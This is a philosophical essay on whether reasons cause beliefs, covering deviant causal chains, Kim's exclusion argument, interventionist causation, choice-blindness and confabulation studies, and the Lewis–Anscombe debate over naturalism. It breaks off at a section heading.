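A reason can cause a belief without being the reason for which a person holds it. In a case that Moore takes from Alvin Plantinga, a man suddenly sees Silvia and is so rattled that he drops his tea, which burns his leg. His belief that he has seen Silvia causes him to believe that his leg hurts, but the second belief isn't based on the first. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

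Davidson found the same problem with actions. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would have given him a reason to make, yet he didn't let go intentionally. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action.

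Moore favours the reply that a reason must cause a belief *because of its reasonableness*. The sight of Silvia led to the belief about the leg because it was rattling, not because it supported the belief. This case is easy because seeing Silvia doesn't support any conclusion about legs.

Inspector Mallet, another character in the literature that Moore discusses, is a better test. He finds a murder victim's handkerchief in a professor's dustbin, which is good evidence against the professor. But the discovery makes him reminisce about his aunt, whom he associates with the professor, and this leads him to believe that the professor is guilty. The handkerchief both supports and causes his belief, yet he doesn't believe it for that reason. Moore's condition gives the right result, because the support played no part in producing the belief. It is less clear how support could play a part, since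 a relation between propositions can't cause anything.

Other philosophers drop the causal condition. On the "doxastic" theory, a person bases a belief on a reason if she believes that it is a good reason for that belief. The best-known example in favour of a non-causal view comes from a 1971 paper by Lehrer. A lawyer believes his client is innocent of a murder because of a tarot reading. He then reviews the evidence and finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. The crime is so horrible that the argument alone would not have persuaded anyone, including him, and only his faith in the tarot reading keeps him convinced. Lehrer held that the lawyer nevertheless knows his client is innocent, because he understands how the evidence proves it.

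The lawyer can defend his conclusion with a good argument, which the superstitious juror may be unable to do. But if he found a hole in the argument, he would still believe his client was innocent, so his belief doesn't seem to rest on the argument. The doxastic theory is also demanding. A four-year-old who sees wet streets and infers that it has been raining may have no beliefs about what is a good reason for what. Some philosophers combine the two theories, but a combined theory still has to deal with deviant causes.

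### Tumours, tarot cards and ordinary neurons

Moore argues that no belief is properly based on a brain process. He starts with "bad basing", in which a person has good reasons for a belief but something else causes it, such as a hope, a prejudice, a tarot card or a tossed coin. He thinks these causes are bad bases because they have no logical connection with the belief, not because they are unreliable. A tarot card would lack that connection even if the cards were always right. A reliabilist would not accept this as a general claim about justification, but Moore limits his argument to beliefs inferred from other beliefs.

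Moore next considers brains that are not working normally. Holmes has evidence that Greta is the murderer, but he believes it because of a brain lesion. Smith has a tumour that causes him to believe he has a tumour. In an example from George Pappas, technicians have wired a man to a machine that can induce beliefs. Just as he is working out where a puzzle piece goes, they induce the belief that it goes there. If the machine also stops his own reasoning from having any effect, he doesn't believe this for his reasons. Moore adds that the result would be the same without the technicians, if a satellite sent signals to an implant in the man's brain whenever light struck it.

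According to Moore, ordinary brain processes fail in the same way. When sodium ions enter a neuron and it fires, nothing in this process, considered physically, stands in a logical relation to a belief. People can also usually reflect on their reasons and revise them, but they can't find the relevant neurons by introspection or decide how many ions will enter a cell. Someone could perhaps watch their brain activity on a scanner while deliberating, but Moore thinks people's access to their reasons has to be much easier than that.

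This conclusion rules out only basing a belief on a brain process *as* a brain process. Moore allows that a person's reasons may be realized in brain processes, as a chess king may be realized in ivory. He also allows that reasons may be identical with brain processes, provided that they cause beliefs because of their reasonableness and not because of their physical properties. So if T, the process in Jones's brain, is his thought that the tie is green, Moore's argument doesn't prevent Jones from basing his belief about the jacket on T.

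His points about access and revision don't count against such an identity either. A woman can see whether a glass contains water without being able to see whether it contains hydrogen. And if Jones's thoughts are brain processes, he changes his brain whenever he changes his mind, although he couldn't do it by aiming at particular neurons.

The comparison with lesions and tumours is the weakest part of the argument. The lesion, rather than his evidence, caused Holmes's belief, and presumably would have caused it even if the evidence had pointed to someone else. Ordinary neurons resemble the lesion only if they, rather than reasons, cause beliefs. If the first juror's reasons are realized in the processes that led to her verdict, those processes do not compete with her reasons as causes. Moore likens the case he has in mind to epiphenomenalism, the view that brain states do all the causing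 and the accompanying mental states have no effects. If that view were true, nobody would have properly based beliefs, but it needs a separate argument.

### The man on the ladder

Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, argued that a complete science of the brain would leave intentions no role in explaining human movement. He imagined a theory that explained every movement of the human body except those caused by outside forces. Under its laws, an organism with a certain structure would make a certain movement whenever it was in a certain neural state. The laws would not refer to what anyone wants or intends.

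Suppose the wind has blown a man's hat onto a roof, and he climbs a ladder to get it back. Malcolm thinks this everyday explanation relies on the principle that if a man is set on getting his hat and believes he has to climb a ladder to do so, and nothing whatever interferes, then he climbs. He thinks no experiment could refute this principle, because a man who stayed on the ground would not have been set on getting his hat. But neuroscientists might still prove that the principle never applies to anyone.

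Melden had held that the two kinds of explanation can't conflict because they are irrelevant to each other, but Malcolm thinks they do conflict. If the man's neural states were enough to move him up the ladder, he would have moved up it in the same way without any intention of getting his hat. But to say that his intention caused the movement implies that he wouldn't have moved as he did without that intention.

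Malcolm compares the climber to a man who turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric mechanism, unconnected with the knob, opens the door. The man hasn't opened the door, because nothing he did had any effect on it. Malcolm argues that if a mechanism in the man's nervous system moves his hand whatever he intends, it isn't right to say that *he* moves his hand either. (He also argues that nobody could consistently assert that such a theory is true.)

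In his 1969 reply, Goldman accepted that a cause must normally be necessary for its effect, but he argued that an intention can be necessary for a movement even when a neural state is sufficient for it. Suppose a full bath weighs 300 kilograms, which is enough to break the floor beneath it. The floor might still have held if the bath had been empty, because the bath would have weighed much less. Similarly, if the man couldn't have been in that neural state without intending to get his hat, then without the intention he would have been in a different state and might have stayed on the ground. Malcolm's argument depends on removing the intention while keeping the neural state exactly the same, which may not be possible.

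Malcolm considered and dismissed the suggestion that the intention simply is the neural state, partly because he saw no sense in trying to discover whether an intention is located in someone's brain. His dismissal seems too quick, for the same reason as Bennett and Hacker's similar point about deciding to get married. At the end of his paper, Malcolm admitted that he had not really proved the two kinds of explanation incompatible, and he hoped to provoke a convincing defence of their compatibility.

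Goldman exposed the gap in Malcolm's argument, but this did not show that intentions cause movements. A falling barometer regularly precedes a storm without causing it, and intentions might likewise accompany neural states without causing anything.

### One event under two descriptions

Davidson's anomalous monism holds that at least some mental events are physical events, rather than merely being paired with them. He called it "anomalous" because no strict laws cover mental events described in mental terms. On this theory, the man's noticing his hat on the roof is an event in his nervous system. That event can cause him to climb the ladder, and no separate neural event competes with it as the cause.

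Davidson argues that no strict laws connect beliefs with physical states. He asks how we could say, without mental terms, that a man believes there is life on Mars. We might say that he produces the sound "Yes" when he hears the sounds "Is there life on Mars?" But his response shows what he believes only if he understands English and means to answer the question. If we try to state these conditions in physical terms, we need still more conditions about what he notices, wants or believes.

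We also can't assign beliefs to the man one at a time, because they have to fit into a reasonably consistent pattern, which we may have to revise when we learn more. Davidson thought physics has no comparable requirement of rationality, and he concluded that exact laws can't link beliefs with physical states. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he also rejected strict laws linking mental states with one another, but he accepted rough generalizations, such as that people who are set on getting their hats back tend to fetch ladders. He admitted that his arguments against strict laws didn't amount to a proof.

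Critics complained that, on this theory, mental events are causes, but their being mental makes no difference to what they cause. The tenor's top C sets off an avalanche because it is loud, whatever word he is singing. If strict laws involve only physical properties, perhaps the climber's noticing moves his legs only because it is a certain pattern of neural firing. What he noticed would then be as irrelevant to the movement as the tenor's word is to the avalanche.

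In "Thinking Causes" (1993), Davidson answered that causation relates events however we describe them, so it makes no sense to say that an event causes something in virtue of one property and not another. This may protect his theory, but it would also rule out Moore's treatment of Inspector Mallet, which depended on saying that the handkerchief moved Mallet by reminding him of his aunt and not by being evidence. To keep this distinction, we have to explain how a belief's content can matter to what the belief causes.

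### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim, the critic of Quine's naturalized epistemology, argued for many years that content can't matter in this way if it is something over and above the physical. His "exclusion argument" goes roughly as follows, applied to Jones at the moment when he decides to buy the tie:

1. Jones's believing that the tie will go with his jacket causes his hand to move towards his wallet.
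2. If a physical event has a cause at a given time, it has a sufficient physical cause at that time. So some state of Jones's brain is a sufficient cause of the movement.
3. Jones's having the belief is not the same thing as his being in that brain state, or in any other physical state.
4. If an event has a sufficient cause at a given time, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at that time, unless the event is overdetermined, as a death is when two fatal bullets strike at once.
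5. The movement of Jones's hand is not overdetermined.

Steps 2 to 5 imply that the belief doesn't cause the movement, which contradicts step 1, so at least one of the five must be false.

Step 2 is the claim that the physical world is causally closed. It resembles Malcolm's assumption of a complete neurophysiological theory, but it doesn't require anyone to have found the theory. Kim also avoids Malcolm's mistake of claiming that Jones would have reached for his wallet without the belief. He asks instead what the belief could contribute when the brain state is already enough to cause the action.

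The argument also applies to beliefs that cause other beliefs. Suppose Jones's thought that the tie is green leads him to believe it will go with his jacket. This second belief depends on some state of his brain at the time, and Kim argued that the thought could produce the belief only by producing that brain state. But the brain state is a physical event, so by step 2 it already has a sufficient physical cause. If this argument works, no belief ever causes another. On the causal account of basing, nobody would then be doxastically justified in believing anything he inferred, and the first juror's belief would be no better justified than the second's.

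Kim didn't accept that beliefs cause nothing. He used the argument to challenge step 3, which philosophers accept if they think the mind depends on the brain but mental properties aren't physical ones. He thought beliefs can be defined by what they do. To have a belief is to be in some state that does a certain job, and the brain state that does the job in Jones is all his belief is on that occasion. There is then only one cause, so the belief and the brain state don't compete. This fits well with Sellars's account of thoughts as whatever plays a certain role. But different brain states might do the same job in different people, or in Jones on different days. Many philosophers conclude that the belief can't be the same property as any one of those brain states, and they would rather reject step 4.

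### Changing one thing at a time

One way to reject step 4 is to say that causes are what make a difference to their effects. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward explained causation in terms of interventions, like those scientists make in experiments. Roughly, one thing causes another if we could change the second by intervening on the first, as long as the intervention doesn't affect the second by some other route. Turning up a thermostat makes a room warmer, but pushing up the needle of the room's thermometer doesn't.

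Suppose the physiologist can put Jones's brain into any of five patterns while he holds the tie. Three of them realize the belief that it will go with his jacket, and the other two don't. She finds the following:

| Pattern | Does Jones believe that the tie will go with his jacket? | Does he buy it? | When does he reach for his wallet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | After 0.40 seconds |
| B | Yes | Yes | After 0.43 seconds |
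| C | Yes | Yes | After 0.46 seconds |
| D | No | No | Never |
| E | No | No | Never |

Jones was actually in pattern A and bought the tie. He would still have bought it if she had put him into B or C, but not if she had removed his belief by putting him into D or E. Every change in whether he has the belief changes whether he buys the tie, but many changes of pattern do not.

On Woodward's account, both the belief and pattern A cause the purchase, since changing A to D would also prevent it. But nobody can remove the belief and leave pattern A in place, so the two are not independent causes, as two bullets would be.

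Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009) used a stricter test, which requires that the effect would occur if the cause were present and would not occur if it were absent. They apply it by asking what would have happened in the most similar situation without the supposed cause. If Jones had not been in pattern A, he would probably have been in something very like it, such as B, and he would still have bought the tie. So pattern A was enough for the purchase but fails the test, while the belief passes. If we ask instead why he reached for his wallet after 0.40 seconds and not 0.43, the pattern passes and the belief fails, because he has the same belief in both cases and only the pattern differs.

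On either test, a sufficient brain state doesn't automatically exclude a belief as a cause, so step 4 is false as a general principle. Whether the brain state or the belief makes the difference depends on the effect we are asking about, so we have to check case by case. If Jones had bought the tie only in pattern A, the belief would have failed the stricter test.

Kim could object that the physiologist could describe the result without mentioning belief, since she could say that Jones buys the tie when he is in A, B or C. She could, and being in one of those states makes the same difference as having the belief. But she would need to know why A, B and C belong on the list and D doesn't. The three patterns may share no physiological feature, only the role that makes each of them a realization of the belief. If she did find a shared physiological feature, she might have discovered what the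 belief is in Jones, but that wouldn't show that the belief has no effect on what he does.

It is harder to answer an epiphenomenalist, who will point out that whenever the physiologist changed the belief, she also changed the pattern, so perhaps the pattern alone produced the effect. Defenders of the interventionist view reply that we shouldn't try to hold the pattern fixed. We couldn't test whether a full bath is more likely than an empty one to break a floor if we had to empty the bath while leaving every litre of water in it. This is a good reply if the pattern realizes the belief in the way that the litres make up the contents of the bath. But the experiment doesn't establish that it does, because the table would look the same if the belief were a separate by-product of the pattern.

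Kim also thought that a cause must *produce* its effect, as one billiard ball moves another. A gardener who forgets to water the roses makes a difference to them without producing anything. If all causation were production, beliefs might cause nothing, but neurons might cause nothing either, because the particles that make up each neuron seem to do all the producing. Kim answered that a whole can have causal powers that none of its parts has, as a ten-kilogram table does. This answer preserves the causal powers of neurons by identifying them with particles in a certain arrangement, and it works for beliefs only if we can identify them with something physical in a similar way. Difference-making seems more useful for explaining why Jones bought the tie, since it identifies what would have had to be different for him to leave the shop without it.

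### Does content make the difference?

The table treats the belief as a role that several patterns can play. If the content of a brain state depends instead on its history, as Millikan thinks, the experiment gives less support to the view that reasons are causes. Jacobson argues in *Anxiety about the internal* that such a history adds nothing to the causal powers of the neural mechanisms. A birthday cake may be the perfect gift and also give its recipient a rash. The ingredients cause the rash, but whether the cake is a perfect gift depends on its social setting. Jacobson concludes that explanations by reasons are not causal, though they may still explain actions by placing them in the context of norms.

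If lightning assembled an exact copy of Jones in pattern A, the copy would reach for the wallet after 0.40 seconds, even though it had no history. So content that depends on history doesn't make the difference at that moment. Fred Dretske suggested in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that it may have made a difference earlier. A thermostat's switch turns on the boiler, but it has that effect because an electrician wired it that way. Similarly, Jones's years of learning about colours and clothes may explain why pattern A now leads him to reach for his wallet. This gives content a causal role, although content doesn't set off the movement.

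Even a belief whose content makes a difference might have its effects in the wrong way, as Inspector Mallet's does. Interventions can help explain what it means for a reason to cause a belief because of its reasonableness. Suppose Mallet had instead found the murder weapon in the dustbin, which is better evidence but doesn't remind him of his aunt. If he would not have suspected the professor, then his actual suspicion didn't depend on how well the evidence supported it. If an old hatbox that reminded him of her would have made him just as suspicious, then the reminder caused his suspicion. A good detective would suspect the professor after finding the weapon, but not after finding the hatbox.

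The same test separates the two jurors. If a witness who gave the defendant an alibi confesses to lying, the first juror will have doubts, while the second will remain convinced unless someone shows him a different horoscope. The test also works for the spilled tea. If someone later persuades the man that the woman wasn't Silvia, he will still believe that his leg hurts.

The physiologist could run these tests without denying that every step has a neural cause. She would check whether many different neural patterns lead to the same verdict when they realize equally good evidence, and whether the verdict changes when the evidence gets worse. An ordinary brain can pass, but one with Moore's lesion fails because the lesion would make Holmes suspect Greta whatever the evidence was.

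Passing the test is a matter of degree, since few jurors respond to every weakness in the evidence. It also depends on what the tester counts as good evidence. A gambler who expects tails after four heads, and stops expecting it when he learns that one of the tosses was really tails, is responding carefully to something he takes for a reason. The physiologist could trace this response through his brain as easily as the first juror's, but she would have to know some probability theory to say he was wrong.

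## Do the reasons people give explain what they think and do?

The physiologist could test whether a juror's verdict depends on the evidence, but in ordinary life we ask the juror. Her answer is useful only if she can tell which of her reasons led to her verdict. Since the 1970s psychologists have described many cases in which people apparently can't tell this, and some psychologists have concluded that people work out their own reasons afterwards, much as a stranger would.

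### The right-hand stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes two studies presented to shoppers as consumer surveys. In one, 52 people chose the best-quality pair from four pairs of nylon stockings and explained their choice. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. In the other study, 378 people judged four different nightgowns and also favoured those on the right. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

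Nisbett and Wilson argue that people don't observe what causes their choices. They rely on a theory about what usually makes someone choose a pair of stockings, and they are right about themselves only when the theory is. In another study, 152 students read an episode from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Cutting the description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the episode, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had added to the episode's effect on them. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. So the readers seemed to know no more about their own reactions than outsiders did.

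These studies don't show how often people are wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected mistakes. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, also called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective. They argued that the new data could reflect "demand characteristics", the cues that suggest to participants how they are supposed to behave. For example, when an interviewer asks someone to explain her choice of stockings, she may feel that she ought to have an explanation.

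A pair of stockings' position and its apparent quality may both explain why a shopper chooses it. Suppose a woman feels each pair in turn, and the last seems the smoothest only because she feels it last. If she chooses it because it seems the smoothest, its position explains her impression, and her impression is still her reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection, that sceptics about the stocking study confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. To test whether her impression affected her choice, we could roughen the last pair and see whether she still chose it. Nisbett and Wilson didn't do this, so they showed that shoppers had overlooked a cause, but not that the shoppers' stated reasons had no effect.

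Their study of word association is harder to explain in this way. They had 81 students memorize pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked for the name of a detergent. On average, memorizing such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, like "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. Students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said, for example, that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box. But about half of those who gave an expected answer would presumably have given it anyway. Their explanations might have been correct, but we can't identify these students from the experiment.

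### Defending the other face

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested whether individuals would explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13 per cent) at the time. Even including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was no more than 26 per cent. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

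Participants explained the switched choices with about as much confidence, detail and feeling as the genuine ones. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde, so the reasons they gave can't have been why they made the original choice. Others described the woman they had originally chosen, for instance by praising her smile while holding a picture of someone solemn, and so seem to have given their original reason.

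The two sets of explanations were so similar that we can't identify a genuine explanation just from how confident or detailed it is. Johansson and colleagues mention a "radical reading" of this similarity, on which people normally confabulate, meaning that they sincerely give made-up explanations. The similarity doesn't support that reading, just as a good forgery's resemblance to a real signature doesn't suggest that most signatures are forgeries.

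People may not care much which face they choose, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) repeated the trick with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements and left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked her to read the statement aloud and explain her answer.

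Participants corrected just under half of the reversals, usually supposing that they had misread the question. But 69 per cent accepted at least one, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally, at least once, for the opposite of what they had first said, according to three raters who did not know the original answers. People with more extreme opinions noticed reversals more often, but even when they had marked the end of the scale, they missed nearly a third.

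These people may still have had real reasons for their first answers, because most people can see reasons on both sides of a question such as surveillance. A participant might have thought about terrorism the first time, decided that privacy mattered more, and marked her answer accordingly. When she later defended surveillance by mentioning terrorism, she would have been citing something she had actually considered, but she would have been wrong about which consideration had decided her first answer.

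### Did they really not notice?

Participants might have noticed the switches and been too polite or puzzled to say so. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews afterwards had ruled this out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this possibility more directly with 64 people in two computerized experiments. They measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and later asked participants to pick out the switched pictures.

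In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and each saw the wrong one eight times. They objected to 56 per cent of the switches at the time, or 92 per cent including those they identified only later. Ten people never objected at the time, but later they correctly identified, on average, between six and seven of their eight switches. Nine of the ten said they had taken the wrong pictures to be part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened at switched pictures they hadn't objected to.

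Eight of the ten participants who did not report a switch at the time later said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they hadn't chosen. This is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that people who don't report a switch haven't noticed it. If the eight knew at the time, they were playing along, and their explanations tell us little about how people explain choices they believe they made.

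However, the second experiment used black-and-white faces, as many earlier studies had, and its 23 participants neither reported nor later identified 26 per cent of the switches. Grassi and colleagues also acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to experiments that use sleight of hand. It seems likely that some people in the earlier studies noticed the switches and kept quiet, and that others were fooled.

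Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) made it easier to object in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*. In their first experiment, 77 students explained each choice of face by clicking a button, and one button always read "I chose the other card". The students still detected only about one in five switches. So reluctance to accuse the experimenter aloud probably doesn't explain all the missed switches, although a student who doubted her own memory might not have pressed the button either.

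### The chicken and the shovel

Older and stranger cases come from "split-brain" patients. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Each half controls the hand on the opposite side of the body and receives what the patient sees on that side. The left half usually controls speech as well.

In a famous test by the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, a patient's left hemisphere received a picture of a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a picture of a snowy scene. When asked to point to related pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had no information about the snow, but he still gave an explanation when the experimenter asked about the shovel. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* reports that he said it was simple, since the claw went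 with the chicken. He added that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken coop, as *Creative brains* reports. Gazzaniga explained such answers by positing an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, a system that turns incomplete information into a connected story.

Later researchers have found that the division between the hemispheres is less complete than first thought. *Visual integration across fixation*, a 2023 study, notes that split-brain patients can detect and locate things anywhere in view, and can report them in speech or with either hand. The chicken case still stands, because a man can know that something appeared on his left without knowing that it was snow. But it concerns one man after a rare operation, so while it shows that a person can sincerely give a false explanation of what he has just done, it doesn't show that people with intact brains usually do.

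There was also a good reason for the patient to choose the shovel with his left hand, since people use shovels to clear snow. Something in him responded to that connection between shovels and snow, and the connection explains his choice better than any story about chicken coops. So a reason still explained his choice, even though he was wrong about which one.

### Choosing a house

We can test whether people ever act on the reasons they state by varying the things they cite and seeing whether their choices change. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five such studies with 1,144 people in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In the first, participants made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes. Each home had nine listed features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, which varied from choice to choice. Afterwards participants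 reported how much they had cared about each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the actual choices.

The average correlation was 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. It was 0.86 in a second study of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Many participants had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only slightly. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

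Morris and colleagues also tested Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people know no more about their own choices than an outsider could infer. They showed observers all of a participant's choices and paid them according to how accurately they inferred that participant's weights. The observers did worse than the participants themselves, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. The participants must therefore have had information that the observers lacked, most likely from being aware of what they were thinking as they chose.

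The conditions favoured self-knowledge, because the researchers listed every feature in a table and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Shoppers choosing stockings have no table that lists "on the far right" as a feature. Participants were also much less accurate about how they combined the features overall, which only 35 to 47 per cent reported correctly. Still, a participant who said she had chosen mainly by size was usually right, in the sense that changing the sizes would have changed her choices.

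These were choices, not beliefs, but Marchant's experiment also provides some evidence about beliefs. Halfway through, the computer appeared to crash, and an actor playing a researcher came to fix it. He acted competent with some students and obviously incompetent with others. At the next switch, 44 per cent of the students who had met the incompetent researcher pressed "I chose the other card", compared with 11 per cent of those who had met the competent one and 13 per cent of a group who had seen no crash.

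A student who sees a face she doesn't remember choosing has to decide whether she or the laboratory has made a mistake. Signs that the laboratory is badly run are evidence that the mistake was the laboratory's, and the students' answers moved in the direction this evidence supports. All three groups pressed the button on fewer than 5 per cent of the trials without a switch, so the students had not simply become more inclined to press it. The effect had faded by the last switch, when the groups no longer differed significantly. The actor may also have changed what students were willing to report and not what they believed, in which case they were still responding to a reason, but it was a reason for speaking up.

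### The experimenters' own reasons

All these experiments concern the basing relation, the link between a belief or choice and the reasons it is based on. When a man says he chose a woman for her dark hair, but he had actually rejected her, his reason does not explain his choice, whether or not dark hair is attractive.

We also can't reasonably conclude from these experiments that people never believe or do anything for a reason. Johansson and colleagues believe in choice blindness because participants noticed so few switches, and they expect readers to believe in it for the same reason. If nobody ever believed anything because of the evidence, neither would psychologists, and none of them could consistently offer their data as their reason for concluding this. This doesn't prove that people do believe or act for reasons, since a conclusion can be true even if nobody can rationally reach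 it.

Evidence shaped what Nisbett and Wilson concluded. They admit that most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and that their predictions of the results were no more accurate than their participants' explanations. In the stocking and nightgown studies, they were trying to influence people with smells and found the effect of position by accident. If they had merely been defending what they already thought, they would presumably have argued that the smells had an effect.

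### Reasons that arrive late

Suppose a participant in the park opposes surveillance, falls for the trick, and argues that surveillance prevents terrorist attacks. Her argument had nothing to do with her original answer, but if it is a good argument, it gives her propositional justification for the view she is now defending. At that moment, she probably accepts the view because she thinks it was hers all along, so she doesn't yet hold it because of the argument.

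In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of trick in three studies of religious belief, with questions such as whether there is life after death. Many participants endorsed and justified the reverse of what they had first said, and their religious attitudes then moved in that direction by more than one standard deviation, which is a large effect. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 review, concludes more generally that a person's report can become a cause of her later states. The shift alone doesn't show whether participants had persuaded themselves with their own arguments or had trusted what looked like their own answers. But if the arguments did persuade them, reasons they gave to explain a belief had become reasons for which they held it.

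Sellars's account of knowledge allows for reasons that a person thinks of only after forming a belief. Jones may not think about the light until the shopkeeper challenges him, but he knew all along that it was good and would have hesitated if it hadn't been. The participant in the park had no such connection to her argument when she gave her first answer.

Her case also suggests that "being able to justify what one says" must require more than fluency. If she can argue equally well for whichever answer the experimenter shows her, her ability to argue gives neither answer much support. What she would do if her argument failed matters more. Suppose she learns that surveillance has not prevented any attacks. If she then becomes less confident that it should be permitted, she holds her view at least partly for the reason she gave, even though she first thought of that reason while defending an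 answer she had never given. If she instead finds another argument, and then another when that one fails, her view probably rests on something else.

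## Can a causal explanation of a belief be accepted as final?

Suppose the physiologist finishes her work on Jones. She can trace every step from the light on the tie to his saying "This is green", and from there to his reaching for his wallet. Someone might call this the final explanation of his beliefs, which could mean any of four things:

- It is *complete*. Every step has a cause of the kind she studies, so there is no gap for anything else to fill.
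- It is *enough for prediction*. Anyone who knew the earlier steps could work out what Jones would come to believe.
- It is *exclusive*. No other explanation of his beliefs is true.
- It is *decisive*. It settles whether he, or anyone else, should hold those beliefs.

A causal explanation of a result can be complete without showing that the result is correct. When a shop assistant enters 17 and 25 into a till, it displays 42. An engineer could have predicted this and can explain it completely in terms of voltages. But the till also displays 42 because 17 and 25 make 42 and its makers designed it to add, so the engineer's explanation is not the only one. Somebody still has to do the sum to find out what the customer owes, because a faulty till that displayed 43 would have an equally complete causal explanation.

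People can also predict events without a complete explanation of them, as sailors did with tide tables long before anyone understood the tides. Conversely, the tumbling of a die may have a complete explanation that nobody could use in time to place a bet.

People who argue about the causes of belief often show that an explanation is final in one of these senses and conclude that it is final in another.

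### The muzzled dog and the black dog

C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar and popular defender of Christianity, argued in *Miracles* (1947) that naturalism undermines all reasoning, including any reasoning in its favour. He used "naturalism" to mean the view that nothing exists except nature, a single interlocked system in which everything happens because of something else.

Lewis compares two explanations of a man's belief that a certain dog is dangerous. The man may have often seen the dog muzzled and noticed that messengers avoid the house. Or a black dog may have bitten him as a child, leaving him afraid of all black dogs, including this one. The muzzle supports his belief, but the childhood bite discredits it. Even if the fear it left is irresistible, Lewis considers the bite an irrational cause. He concludes that a thought is not valid if irrational causes can fully explain it, and he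 thinks everyone applies this rule constantly. For example, nobody looks for snakes when a man with delirium tremens says the house is full of them.

Lewis then applies the rule to all thoughts. If naturalism is true, every thought is a product of the whole system of nature, which isn't rational. Even the best scientific reasoning would have the same sort of cause as the thoughts of a man with a piece of bone pressing on his brain, and would be worth no more. Lewis found a short version of the argument in the work of the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had written that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his thinking, he had no reason to suppose his beliefs were true, and hence no reason to suppose his brain was made of atoms.

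A naturalist might answer that natural selection eliminated people whose habits of thought were unreliable. Lewis replies that we know about natural selection only by inference, so we can't use it to prove that inference is valid. He is right, but his reply, like the argument that neuroscience can't justify logic, works only against someone who hopes to prove from scratch that inference can be trusted. Natural selection may still explain how animals became capable of inference.

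### Anscombe's reply

On 2 February 1948, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe read a reply to Lewis at the Socratic Club in Oxford. According to *What Lewis really did to Miracles* (Smilde, 2011), she agreed that naturalism, as Lewis defined it, was untenable, but thought he had attacked it in the wrong way.

Anscombe distinguished "irrational" causes of belief from "non-rational" ones. Wishful thinking and delirium are irrational causes, and we distrust the beliefs they produce because we have found that those beliefs tend to be unreasonable. The firing of a neuron is merely non-rational. Nobody has found that non-rational causes in general tend to produce unreasonable beliefs, so learning that a belief has a neural cause does not give us the same reason to distrust it.

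She also questioned what Lewis could mean by doubting whether reasoning is valid. People learn to tell valid from invalid reasoning by looking at examples and having someone explain what is wrong with the invalid ones. Naturalism doesn't prevent anyone from giving these explanations, and once we have used them to judge a piece of reasoning valid, it is unclear what doubt remains.

Anscombe's most important objection was that "why", "because" and "explanation" have several senses, and that whether an explanation is complete depends on what someone wants explained. A kettle is boiling because the gas is heating it, and also because Peter wants a cup of tea. The physical explanation can be complete without mentioning the tea. Anscombe applied the same point to belief, arguing that if a man has good reasons for what he thinks, and they are genuinely his reasons, "then his thought is rational,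 whatever causal statements we make about him."

A causal explanation of a belief can be complete without ruling out other explanations or settling whether the belief is justified. This point doesn't depend on any special theory of the mind, and it defeats the rule Lewis stated in 1947. The childhood bite discredits the man's belief that the dog is dangerous because he would have believed it however gentle the dog was. But the fact that certain cells fired when he saw the muzzle doesn't show that he would have believed it without seeing the muzzle.

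But much depends on Anscombe's condition that the reasons are "genuinely his". If Davidson was right, a man's reasons are genuinely his only if they cause his belief, so some causal statements do affect whether his thought is rational. One example is the statement that a brain lesion would have made Holmes suspect Greta whatever the evidence was.

### Lewis tries again

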